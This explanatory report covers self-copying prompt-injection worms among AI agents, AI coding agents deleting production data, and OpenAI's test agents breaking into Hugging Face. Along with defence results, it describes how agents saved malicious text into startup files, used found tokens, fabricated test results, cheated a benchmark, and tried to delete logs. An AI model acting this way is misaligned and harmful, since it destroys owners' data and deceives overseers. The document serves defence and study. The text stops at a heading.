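Researchers first built self-copying prompts in 2024. Morris II was an email containing a prompt that an AI assistant retrieved when drafting a reply. Each assistant that processed the email leaked data and forwarded the prompt to the next. Prompt Infection showed that agents working together in one system could pass along an instruction the same way. The experiments showed that such prompts were possible, but the assistants were simplified versions of those people now use.

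Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, tested the unmodified code of OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs a language model as a personal assistant with access to files, a command line and messaging services. Each OpenClaw agent loads a file of standing instructions every time it starts. In the attack, a message, a web page or an add-on led the agent to save malicious text in this file. The agent carried out the attacker's command at its next start and sent the text on to other agents in its group chats.

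The researchers ran 2,250 trials on an isolated network with five language models. They counted a trial as a success only if the agent saved the text, carried out the command and passed the text on. This happened in 63 percent of trials overall, ranging from 40 percent for Kimi-K2.5 to 84 percent for Minimax-M2.5. Malicious add-ons succeeded in 82 percent of trials, direct messages in 55 percent and web pages in 51 percent.

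Letting a compromised agent try up to three times to persuade another raised the attack's success rate for DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54 to 78 percent. No agent removed the text on its own, and in all 90 trials that tested this, the text was still in the file after five restarts.

The researchers also tested the text in chains of up to five agents. It got through 4.8 steps on average when it was carried in an add-on, but only 3.0 when each agent had to write it out again. The models reworded it a little each time, and it gradually sounded less authoritative.

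The commands in these trials collected information about the machine, used up its computing power or fetched further instructions from the attacker. None of them deleted data. Their success rates varied only moderately, from 57 to 69 percent, but agents might well refuse more often if told to erase files.

Zhang and colleagues used these rates to project an outbreak among 40,000 agents. They assumed that each compromised agent contacts five others per round, and so compromises between 2 and 4.2 new agents. If owners cleaned 5 percent of compromised agents in each round, about 95 percent or more of all agents would end up compromised. If owners cleaned half in each round, 37 to 58 percent would still end up compromised.

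Those projections are probably too pessimistic. The figure of five contacts is an assumption, and people in a real group chat might notice an odd request to change an agent's settings. The researchers also expect slower spread and lower success rates outside the laboratory. Still, people might have little time to react. In the recorded example, one agent sent the text to the next less than two minutes after receiving it.

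### Tests with shared documents

A malicious text can also spread between agents that cannot message each other. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated a group of people who each had an assistant with its own private memory. Text could pass between assistants only when people shared documents. The researchers planted an attack in one document. An assistant that read it could store the attack in memory and later write it into an unrelated document for someone else.

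The researchers simulated 36 workplaces and private settings with 3 to 12 assistants each. The attacker's goal reached the memory of 38 percent of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, 47 percent running Kimi-K2.6, 85 percent running GPT-OSS-120B and 98 percent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The goals ranged from preferring a brand of soft drink to repeatedly running software the attacker had chosen.

In larger simulations with 30 assistants, the researchers measured R rather than assuming it. Assistants compromised early on infected an average of between 1.3 and 2.1 others each. R later fell below one because few uncompromised assistants were left. But 53 percent of compromised assistants infected nobody, and the most prolific fifth caused 69 percent of the spread. One document directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps. Clearing an assistant's memory would not have ended that outbreak, because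 it could have picked up the attack again from the same document.

The main version of this attack depended on a server the attacker controlled. Compromised assistants sent each new document to this server, which inserted a fresh copy of the attack. This avoided the gradual rewording seen in AgentWorm. Relying on a server also gave defenders a single address to block. Without the server, an assistant could still copy the attack into documents from memory, but the text deteriorated from one document to the next.

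The attack was harder to develop against stronger models. The researchers used an AI agent to search for wording that worked, and it needed 4,002 runs to succeed against GPT-5.6 Luna. They gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost. At that point, the attack was getting past the first assistant in about a fifth of tests. *Share-Borne AI Virus* warns that this doesn't mean Grok is immune, since Luna had also resisted at a similar stage of the search.

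### Has it happened outside a laboratory?

OpenAI disclosed on 25 September 2026 that, while training its own models, it had found prompts that copy themselves (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). They came from GPT-Red, an AI system that OpenAI built to attack its models and so prepare them for prompt injection. In the simplest example, an email got an assistant to reply in Spanish and quote the whole message, so the reply passed the instruction on.

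In another example, a user asked for a spreadsheet, and the data contained a fake system warning. The model deleted a report and then copied the attack into a file, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026). This is the closest result so far to a self-spreading prompt that destroys data, but it was a single simulated case with a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, so it doesn't show how often such an attack would work. OpenAI had seen no sign of these prompts outside its training environments.

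Researchers have also shown that widely used products had the weakness. The security company Radware found a way to make ChatGPT spread a hidden prompt through a user's email account, which OpenAI fixed on 16 December 2025, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026) describes how Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a document as tiny white text. When someone used that document as a source, Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for Word, followed the instructions and copied them into the new file. Microsoft tried twice to fix the flaw and failed, and Måløy published his findings after 144 days with it still open. This attack spreads only when a person uses an infected document, so it would normally be much slower than one between agents in a group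 chat.

People have already planted malicious prompts for agents to find. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts containing prompt injections aimed at AI readers, which appeared within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. But none of these studies reports an outbreak in which agents in ordinary use copied a malicious prompt to each other. The Shai-Hulud worm spread through real software packages, but it copied itself with ordinary code.

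A self-copying prompt is also different from an AI model that copies itself. The prompt is a short piece of text that uses models its victims already run, while a model would have to move a large file to each new machine and find enough computing power there. Anthropic's researchers suggested that small models might be able to copy themselves within months, but Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* notes that their test used an emulated network that was trivial to break into.

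### Which defences break the chain

Written rules are the easiest defence to add. Zhang and colleagues tested rules taken from instructions that OpenClaw users had published. General advice to be careful lowered the attack's success rate from 65 to 55 percent. The strictest rules, which forbade agents to change their own settings at an outsider's request, lowered it to 37 percent. At that rate, an infected agent that contacts five others per round would still infect 1.85 of them on average. The rules often failed because they were in the same file as the malicious text, and the agent gave both equal authority.

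Training a model to resist attacks works on the same condition. OpenAI now includes self-copying prompts in the training of future models, which should lower the attacks' success rate further, though probably not to zero.

Limits enforced by the surrounding software gave clearer results, because they apply regardless of the model's output. Zhang and colleagues tested restrictions on which commands an agent could run and, separately, a sandbox, which is an isolated environment whose changes disappear when the session ends.

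| Protection | Agent saved the text | Agent ran the attacker's command | Agent passed the text on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Restricted commands | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The restrictions stopped the agents from carrying out the harmful action but hardly affected the spread. This is still a large gain against data destruction, because the prompt can spread without deleting any files. But the restrictions covered only the command line. OpenClaw's separate tool for writing files kept working, which is how the text got into the settings file, and a tool like that might also let an agent overwrite files. To rule out deletion, an owner has to remove permission to delete from all of the agent's accounts and tools.

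The sandbox worked because this attack needed to change a file that survives a restart. It might not stop an attack that travels in shared documents, since writing documents for other people is part of the assistant's job. *Share-Borne AI Virus* instead suggests checking what goes into an assistant's memory. In its test, a filter caught every infected memory produced by the main attack and wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. An attacker who knew about the filter could look for wording that gets past it. The paper also recommends screening the most widely shared documents first, because a few of them caused much of the spread.

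Owners can also require an agent to ask before it does anything drastic. This works only if people read the requests. One OpenClaw user reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and then loosened the setting.

Few owners seem to use the stronger protections. Zhang and colleagues examined 82 OpenClaw configuration files that people had published on GitHub. Three of the files restricted commands, and none used the sandbox. Many of the files were templates or backups, so they can't show how most OpenClaw agents run. But none of the 14 files from active deployments had either protection.

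## Can an AI system destroy data by malfunction, without an attacker?

AI agents have already erased live company data while doing ordinary programming work. In July 2026, several hundred agents broke into another company's systems during a test, though no one had told them to. Each deletion affected one business or service, and the break-in does not seem to have destroyed the other company's data.

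### Replit and PocketOS

Programmers usually keep separate copies of a system. They try out changes in a development or staging copy, while customers use the production copy, which holds the real data. A mistake in the staging copy does little harm as long as nothing connects that copy to production.

Replit sells an AI agent that builds apps on request. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin spent nine days using it to build a front end for a database of business contacts. He then told the agent to "freeze" the code, and when he came back, it had erased the database, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, named after Lemkin's business, dates the deletion to 18 July and says the agent reportedly also fabricated test results.

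The agent could delete the contacts because Replit did not separate development work from the production database. The freeze was only an instruction, and apparently nothing in the software enforced it. According to Lemkin's site, SaaStr, Replit also had no mode for planning changes without putting live code at risk.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore an earlier version of the database. He tried anyway and got the data back, as Fortune (2025) reported. According to SaaStr, the agent was wrong because it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. A user who believed the agent might have given up on data that still existed.

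Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better recovery tools and a planning-only mode.

The PocketOS deletion, in April 2026, began further from the live data. PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, had given a routine task in the staging copy to Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* reports that the agent found that a credential didn't match and looked for a way around the problem instead of asking. In an unrelated file it found an access token, which works like a password for software, for the cloud company Railway. It used the token to delete the storage volume that held PocketOS's live database, and the whole sequence took nine seconds.

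The disruption lasted more than 30 hours, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*.

Railway gave its side in a blog post by Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The command carried a valid token, so Railway's system ran it as it would a command from any customer's script. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway also offered tokens that covered a single project, but Abdelwahab concedes that customers could easily end up with a broader token than they needed. A deletion made on Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours, but the older route the agent used deleted the volume at once.

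SecureWorld reports that the backups were on the same volume and were deleted with it. Abdelwahab says that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps additional disaster-recovery copies at another site. Crane at first understood that the data could not be recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that by 27 April he had announced that Railway had restored the data. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by then.

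Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the older route and to the backups. The delay would protect just as well against a careless employee or an intruder, but only if somebody notices within two days and the agent cannot shorten it.

The agent's written account of its mistake, which SecureWorld calls a confession, is weak evidence of what caused the mistake. A model asked to explain itself afterwards produces a plausible explanation from the text of the session, and that explanation may not match the actual cause.

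### Amazon's disputed outage

In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud service went down after engineers let Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, make changes to it. According to The Standard, the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

Amazon rejects this account. It blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave too much access, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending, in one of the company's 39 regions. Amazon says its storage and database services kept working and no customer contacted it about the interruption.

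Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. That explanation is about how Kiro was able to delete the environment, and the newspaper's is about why it did so, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A person with the same access could also have deleted the environment, but an engineer asked to fix a live service would probably hesitate before deleting it.

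The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that Amazon's AI tools reportedly had the same permissions as human operators and that their changes did not need a second person's review. Amazon made review mandatory only afterwards. The Financial Times also reported a second outage, involving Amazon Q Developer, the assistant into which an intruder had inserted a destructive prompt in July. Amazon says the second outage did not affect any customer-facing service. It calls the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and says it has seen no evidence that they make mistakes more often, but it has not published figures that outsiders could use to check this.

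### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In these cases, the agent harmed only the company using it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets.

Two long reports describe what happened: OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI with access to about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the reasoning the models wrote along the way.

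The test was ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into software through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove that it succeeded. OpenAI ran the agents without some of its usual safeguards because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells in a version with safeguards.

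OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet. But in May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in an internal service they used to install software. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym test gained administrator access to that service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. The agents used the service so heavily that it failed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the gaps it had found and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several warning signs that the company missed or did not act on.

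The main message board appeared on the evening of 8 July, and more than 50 agents were using it within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. A few of them acted as coordinators and handed out hundreds of assignments.

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, and posted them to the board. The attack began early on 11 July, when one agent got a Hugging Face server to return private data. Hundreds of other agents stopped what they were doing and joined in, bringing the total to about 700. By the afternoon they were running their own commands on the company's servers.

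The agents went from one program on one machine to administrator-level access to several clusters, which are groups of machines that a company manages together, in less than 13 hours. OpenAI found that its agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, taken credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They copied some private data, partly encrypted, to public pages. They also edited a private repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's products.

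Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July.

Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion itself, through monitoring that uses a language model to sort real alarms from false ones. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack run entirely by AI agents, but Hugging Face could not identify whose agents they were. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer.

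On 19 July, an alarm alerted OpenAI staff to agents that were attacking the company's own research systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face had already revoked some of them in response to a break-in on its own systems. OpenAI learned from this on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that it was probably responsible. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role the next day, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal model.

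Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, and it rebuilt the affected machines. Neither company's account of the intrusion describes any destruction of Hugging Face's data.

### What the agents were after

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks are unintentionally impossible, because the software can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents had no official way to pass these tasks, and many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat on the test were working on tasks of this kind.

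Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they assumed that the scoring program would also read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first night and passed. They spent days trying to find out how the scorer worked, and they attacked Hugging Face because they thought it might hold other ExploitGym runs that would reveal this.

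Early accounts put this somewhat differently. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for answers to the test and did not know that they were hacking. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's timeline, which also treats the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat. But Hugging Face could see only what the agents did, while Wijk and colleagues could also read the agents' reasoning. They found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected the results to help the group.

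Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That seems right about Hugging Face's systems, but elsewhere the agents did break things and try to delete things when it helped them cheat. Some volunteered to take down the software they had been told to attack, to see whether a modified, easier version would load in its place. Others tried to delete logs showing that they had seen a flag they weren't supposed to have. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified records of commands, all of which were apparently small tests.

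The investigators found no case in which an agent managed to erase the real record of its actions. But the attempts show how a goal that has nothing to do with destruction can give an agent a reason to delete data. A company also needs log files to work out what happened and what to repair.

Models from companies other than OpenAI may also behave this way. Wijk and colleagues note that improvised message boards have appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents, and refer to an AISI report on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing.

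### Three causes of malfunction

Malfunctions of this kind have three main causes, and most of the incidents involve more than one.

At both Replit and PocketOS, an agent made a mistake and had enough permission to do serious damage. Better models should make such mistakes less often, and narrower permissions limit what each mistake can destroy. If the agent at PocketOS had held a token that worked only on the staging copy, it could have deleted test data at worst.

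At Hugging Face, agents pursued the goal of a test beyond the limits they had been given. They had not mistaken someone else's servers for their own. Narrow permissions are less effective against this, because the agents looked for more access whenever they didn't have enough, and found passwords that strangers had left exposed and previously unknown flaws. The PocketOS agent did something similar on a small scale when it took a token from an unrelated file to get past an obstacle.

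People can also misconfigure the system around an agent, which is Amazon's explanation for the Kiro outage. An agent may then follow its instructions exactly and still delete something important because someone gave it the wrong role or connected it to the wrong system. OpenAI also made mistakes of this kind, such as giving many agents the same credential for the software service, which helped them use the service as a message board and later gain administrator access.

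Amazon has an interest in calling the cause "user error", because that blames an engineer's access settings rather than its AI product. But Amazon later decided that a second person should review such changes, which suggests that it did not regard the engineer's settings as the whole problem.

The incidents also differ in how much time there was to stop the damage. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so only a delay or a backup could have helped. OpenAI's agents left signs for weeks before they reached Hugging Face, and the attack then ran for about two days. Someone could have stopped them by ending the test.

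### Has a malfunction erased data at many organisations?

No malfunctioning AI system is publicly known to have deleted data at many organisations at once. Most of what such an event would require has already happened, but in separate incidents.

The PocketOS agent deleted a live database in seconds, and for a while the database's owner thought the backups were gone too. OpenAI's agents got into systems at Hugging Face and other organisations. They took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, and used an account at another company, which OpenAI does not name, to store files. Hundreds of the agents worked together, and the group kept going after individual agents had stopped.

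The agents at Hugging Face obtained something close to control of a management plane. The clusters they entered run on Kubernetes, a system for starting, changing and removing programs across many machines. In at least two clusters they showed that they could create new programs, and on one production machine they had full control. They could probably have deleted data there if they had had a reason to. It is unknown whether they could also have reached Hugging Face's backups, or how much they could have erased before someone cut them off.

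A supplier's AI agent could malfunction and destroy customers' data without having to break into anything. According to the Financial Times, Kiro chose to delete something while it had an operator's permissions at one of the world's largest cloud companies. The damage was limited to one service in one region because that operator's access happened to reach no further. If Kiro had had access to a storage service shared by many companies, the same choice could have affected all of them. CrowdStrike's faulty file spread in much the same way in 2024, although it left the data intact.

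The known incidents don't show how likely an AI system is to destroy data by malfunction. The Replit and PocketOS deletions became known because the users described them publicly, and the Kiro outage because employees talked to a newspaper. Other companies have presumably had similar incidents, restored a backup and not disclosed them. There is also no count of the tasks coding agents complete without deleting anything, so nobody can calculate a rate or compare it properly with the rate for human programmers.

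The Hugging Face attack is far better documented, but the terms of the independent investigation excluded whether the agents would have done more serious harm under other circumstances, which is the question that matters most here. They also excluded everything after 13 July, including the attack on OpenAI's own systems, where the agents gained full administrative control of a cluster on 19 July.

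The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues say these agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. They also say they can't rule out that the agents doing the analysis deceived them deliberately. The account of the main events is probably reliable, since OpenAI and Hugging Face reconstructed them from their own records, but the findings about motives are less certain.

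## Would anyone recognise the attack in time to stop it?

A kill switch protects only the machines an attack has not yet reached, so its value depends on how quickly people use it. When an attack spreads from machine to machine, most of the loss comes near the end.

### What delay costs

Suppose an attack starts on 10 machines in a network of 10,240, and the number hit doubles every 10 minutes. After t minutes it has hit 10 × 2^(t/10) machines. Suppose also that using the kill switch stops the attack everywhere at once.

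| Time of the stop | Machines hit | Share of the network saved |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80 | 99% |
| 60 minutes | 640 | 94% |
| 80 minutes | 2,560 | 75% |
| 90 minutes | 5,120 | 50% |
| 100 minutes | 10,240 | 0% |

The attack hits as many machines in its last 10 minutes as in its first 90. After an hour it has hit only one machine in 16, so it may still look like a local fault, but only 40 minutes remain before it has hit them all.

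Making the network ten times larger would add only about 33 minutes. The doubling time matters much more, because an attack that doubled every minute would reach the whole network in ten minutes. If NotPetya started on one machine at Maersk and spread to 49,000 in seven minutes with a constant doubling time, it doubled about every 27 seconds. Real outbreaks slow down as they run out of new machines to infect, so assuming a constant doubling time overstates how fast they spread near the end.

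An attack through a management plane can proceed at a more even pace. The intruders at Stryker reportedly wiped nearly 80,000 devices in three hours. If they did so at a constant rate, stopping them after one hour would have saved about two thirds of the devices, and stopping them even after two and a half hours would have saved more than 13,000.

### Four stages of delay

To stop an attack, somebody has to notice it (detection), work out what is causing it and who is responsible (attribution), choose a response (decision) and carry it out (execution).

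Detecting an attack can take days from the initial break-in. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's incident response business, gives a median of 14 days for the intrusions it investigated in 2025. Help Net Security's *Ransomware activity peaks outside business hours* (2026) reports a figure of three days from the security company Sophos (2026), based on 661 cases in 70 countries. Mandiant's figure is probably higher because its cases include many spies and North Korean IT workers, who try to stay hidden and had a median of 122 days. Sophos's figure is probably also lower because some of its cases came from customers who pay it to monitor their networks.

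Those days give defenders a chance, because an intruder usually needs time to gain control before destroying anything. Sophos found that attackers took 3.4 hours to reach the server that manages logins across a Windows network. But many victims miss the chance. In the ransomware cases Mandiant investigated, victims first learned of the attack from the attackers 44 percent of the time and from their own staff 41 percent of the time. A ransom note normally appears after the files are encrypted, when a switch can no longer save them.

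Defenders also have less and less time to stop an attack. CrowdStrike (2026) reported that in 2025 criminals took an average of 29 minutes to spread beyond the first system they broke into, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. One criminal group often breaks in and then hands the victim to another, and Mandiant found that the median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so a 22-second handover doesn't mean that the second group starts work immediately. Mandiant still attributes the vast majority of these break-ins to human and organisational failures rather than AI. AI agents that work as fast as JADEPUFFER's, which corrected a failed login in 31 seconds, could reduce the time further.

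Legitimate AI agents also make detection harder, because an attack is harder to tell from an agent's ordinary work. CrowdStrike reported in August 2026 that AI agents generated 2.5 times as many leads for its threat hunters to check as manual activity did.

Attribution can take longer than the attack. Maersk's staff needed three days to understand how NotPetya worked. OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were probably responsible for the Hugging Face attack until nine days after it began. A victim trying to identify a stranger's agents would have less information than OpenAI had.

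Officials can still make a large decision quickly. On 13 November 2026, radar and communications systems became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres from which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) directs US air traffic between airports. The problems began at about 3:30 p.m., according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026). The announcement that no flights could depart came at 3:46 p.m., according to *What's behind the barrage of tech outages?* (Natti, 2026). Officials did not yet know the cause.

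Most organisations would struggle to match those 16 minutes. The FAA has people watching the system at all hours and a well-practised way of stopping departures. Sophos found that attackers launched 88 percent of ransomware outside business hours. With a 40-hour working week, 76 percent of all hours fall outside business hours, so attackers favour nights and weekends less than the figure suggests. Still, the person who can approve a shutdown will usually be at home when an attack starts.

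An old industry target for execution, called 1-10-60, allows one minute to detect an intrusion, 10 to investigate it and 60 to deal with it. Done in sequence, the three steps take 71 minutes, by which time the attack in the example would have hit about 1,370 machines. CrowdStrike's average for how long attackers take to move beyond the first machine is 29 minutes. A team that met the first two targets would understand the intrusion after 11 minutes and could isolate that machine before a typical attacker left it. Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout* (2026) therefore goes too far in calling the target obsolete because of CrowdStrike's average, although the team would be too late to contain an attacker who needs only 27 seconds.

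Attackers can also delay a shutdown. Mandiant has seen them take over the systems that control logins and lock defenders out of their emergency accounts. Defenders may therefore be unable to use a kill switch that requires a login on the compromised network.

### RAND's exercise

RAND, a US research organisation, has tested how people might work out who or what was responsible for a much larger crisis and decide how to respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise, each with a different group of 11 to 14 players. The players acted as the president's most senior national security advisers, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

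In the first turn, the players learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. There were reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the organisers told the players that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories. The agents' motives were unknown.

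The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close technical cooperation, so a wrong guess in the first turn could have ruined the best response in the second.

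The players found some measures worth taking whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But in every run, they doubted that the government could shut down the affected kinds of system on a wide scale. They didn't know which systems were most at risk or how to get the companies that ran them to switch them off. Fear of further attacks made them more willing to accept drastic and disruptive measures.

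An exercise like this can't predict what a real government would do. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts. The scenario also involved deaths and hijacked machines, which would create more pressure to retaliate than lost data. But the disagreement over attribution arose in all four runs. The organisers arguably made the problem too easy by supplying a confirmed answer after a week, since OpenAI needed longer than that to recognise its own agents' attack.

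### The outages of November 2026

The ground stop was one of a series of failures that many people took for an attack. The causes below are those the organisations or officials gave, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages* and IBTimes UK's *Marco Rubio Says US Is 'Not Under Systemic Attack'* (2026). The Straits Times' *‘Malicious’ activity not behind US tech outages, say security officials* is the source for the cause of the National Security Agency (NSA) failure.

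| Start | Organisation | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365 | Hidden software defect, exposed by a shift in network traffic |
| 13 November | FAA | New router that flooded an old network with messages |
| 13 November | Workday (personnel software) | Recovery test that connected to live databases |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Bug in software that processes transactions |
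| 17 November | Apple | Internal update |
| 17 November | NSA | Scheduled maintenance on an internal network |

TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) cites a count by the researcher Rohit Krishnan, who found that it was probably the worst run of major outages since August 2013. Some people suspected Russia or Iran of causing the outages, and others suspected rogue AI agents, according to ITPro's *Analysts dispel ‘conspiracy theories’ surrounding recent tech outages*.

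On 18 November, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress that the outages were separate and came from maintenance and technical changes. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he was "98% confident" that adversaries were not responsible. His number was a personal judgement, and several investigations were still open.

Later findings about the FAA failure support the officials, though the details remain disputed. The FAA's contractor, L3Harris, said on 30 November that two types of router were incompatible. The next day, FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress that a technician had forced through an installation in El Dorado, Arkansas, without knowing that the fibre-optic line was faulty (Texas Public Radio, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*, 2026). On 2 December, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed a misconfigured router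 that sent data round in a loop (WPXI, *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*). All three accounts involve the same installation, and none involves an attacker. But *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports that L3Harris had not handed over its logs 19 days after the failure.

The outages may have shared a cause other than an attack. Clayton said that organisations were patching and upgrading their systems faster than before. In Fox 5 DC's *Top security officials face tough questions over widespread tech outages*, Ari Schwartz, a former White House cybersecurity official, said that companies use AI to find flaws in their software and then break things by rushing out the fixes. This explanation is plausible but unproven for the whole series of outages. Microsoft's defect, for example, had been in its software since July.

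Real attacks at the time made it harder to tell whether the outages were accidents. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that banks and financial firms disclosed cyberattacks on their suppliers in the days after the outages, but said these had not interrupted any services. When the FAA's system for sending safety notices to pilots failed in 2023, many people feared a cyberattack, but contract workers had deleted critical files by mistake. A wiper that erased the same files might have looked the same in the first hour, so an attack could also be mistaken for an accident.

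Bedford said within a day that there was no sign of an attack on the FAA, and the joint assurance to Congress came six days after the first outage. A fast wiper would have finished long before either statement. But the FAA did not need to know whether it was under attack to limit the danger. It first stopped departures, then traced the excess traffic to two sites and blocked them.

That caution caused major travel problems. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m., but the episode led to more than 18,000 cancellations and disrupted over 1.5 million passengers' journeys, according to Hindustan Times' *US could face more serious aviation outages without immediate action, official says* (2026).

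### Automatic triggers and human decisions

Software that isolates machines automatically doesn't have to wait for a person's decision, and it can act before anyone knows who is responsible for the attack. In the example, if the software isolated every affected machine after 10 minutes, the damage would be limited to 20 machines, compared with 640 if people took an hour.

An automatic response can also make an ordinary fault worse. When some of Microsoft's gateway servers stopped responding on 12 November, its systems sent their traffic to the remaining servers, which then failed too. At the worst point, more than 80 percent were unresponsive, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). Moving traffic works well when one server breaks, but here all the servers had the same defect. A protective stop can disrupt work even when there has been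 no attack. Workday shut customers out while it checked data that its own recovery test had made inconsistent, so employees at several client organisations couldn't log in.

The disruption from a false alarm depends mainly on how much the trigger switches off. If each of the 10,240 machines sets off a false alarm once every 1,000 days, the network will have about 10 false alarms a day. About 10 people a day lose some working time if each alarm isolates a single machine, but the organisation can't function if each one shuts down the network.

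A rule that requires several alarms together can still be triggered falsely, because false alarms often aren't independent. If they were, five would occur within 10 minutes less than once a century. A faulty update can make thousands of healthy machines misbehave at the same moment, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024, and a simple trigger couldn't distinguish this from a fast-spreading attack. An attacker who knew the rule could also imitate five infections to make the victim's own defences shut the network down.

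People sometimes fail to act on a warning. OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after a monitoring tool had raised the alarm, two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. Security teams are also under growing pressure to react to weak signals. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) advises them to treat routine malware alerts as urgent because a more dangerous group may follow within seconds. Doing this by hand takes a lot of staff, and automating it means more false alarms.

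Automation is therefore easiest to justify for small, reversible steps, such as isolating one computer or suspending one account. Cutting off a whole network is harder to justify without a person's judgement, except where an attack could destroy something irreplaceable within minutes. An organisation can speed up that decision by agreeing in advance what evidence is enough and authorising whoever is on duty at night to act on it.

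## When has malware been stopped by a kill switch?

The best-known example is WannaCry, a ransomware worm that a British researcher stopped in May 2017 by registering a web address. Police forces have since removed the malicious programs Emotet and PlugX from infected computers by taking over the servers that controlled them. The Shai-Hulud worm of 2025 also depended on services that defenders could shut off, but its second version was written to delete the victim's files if they did.

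### How WannaCry spread

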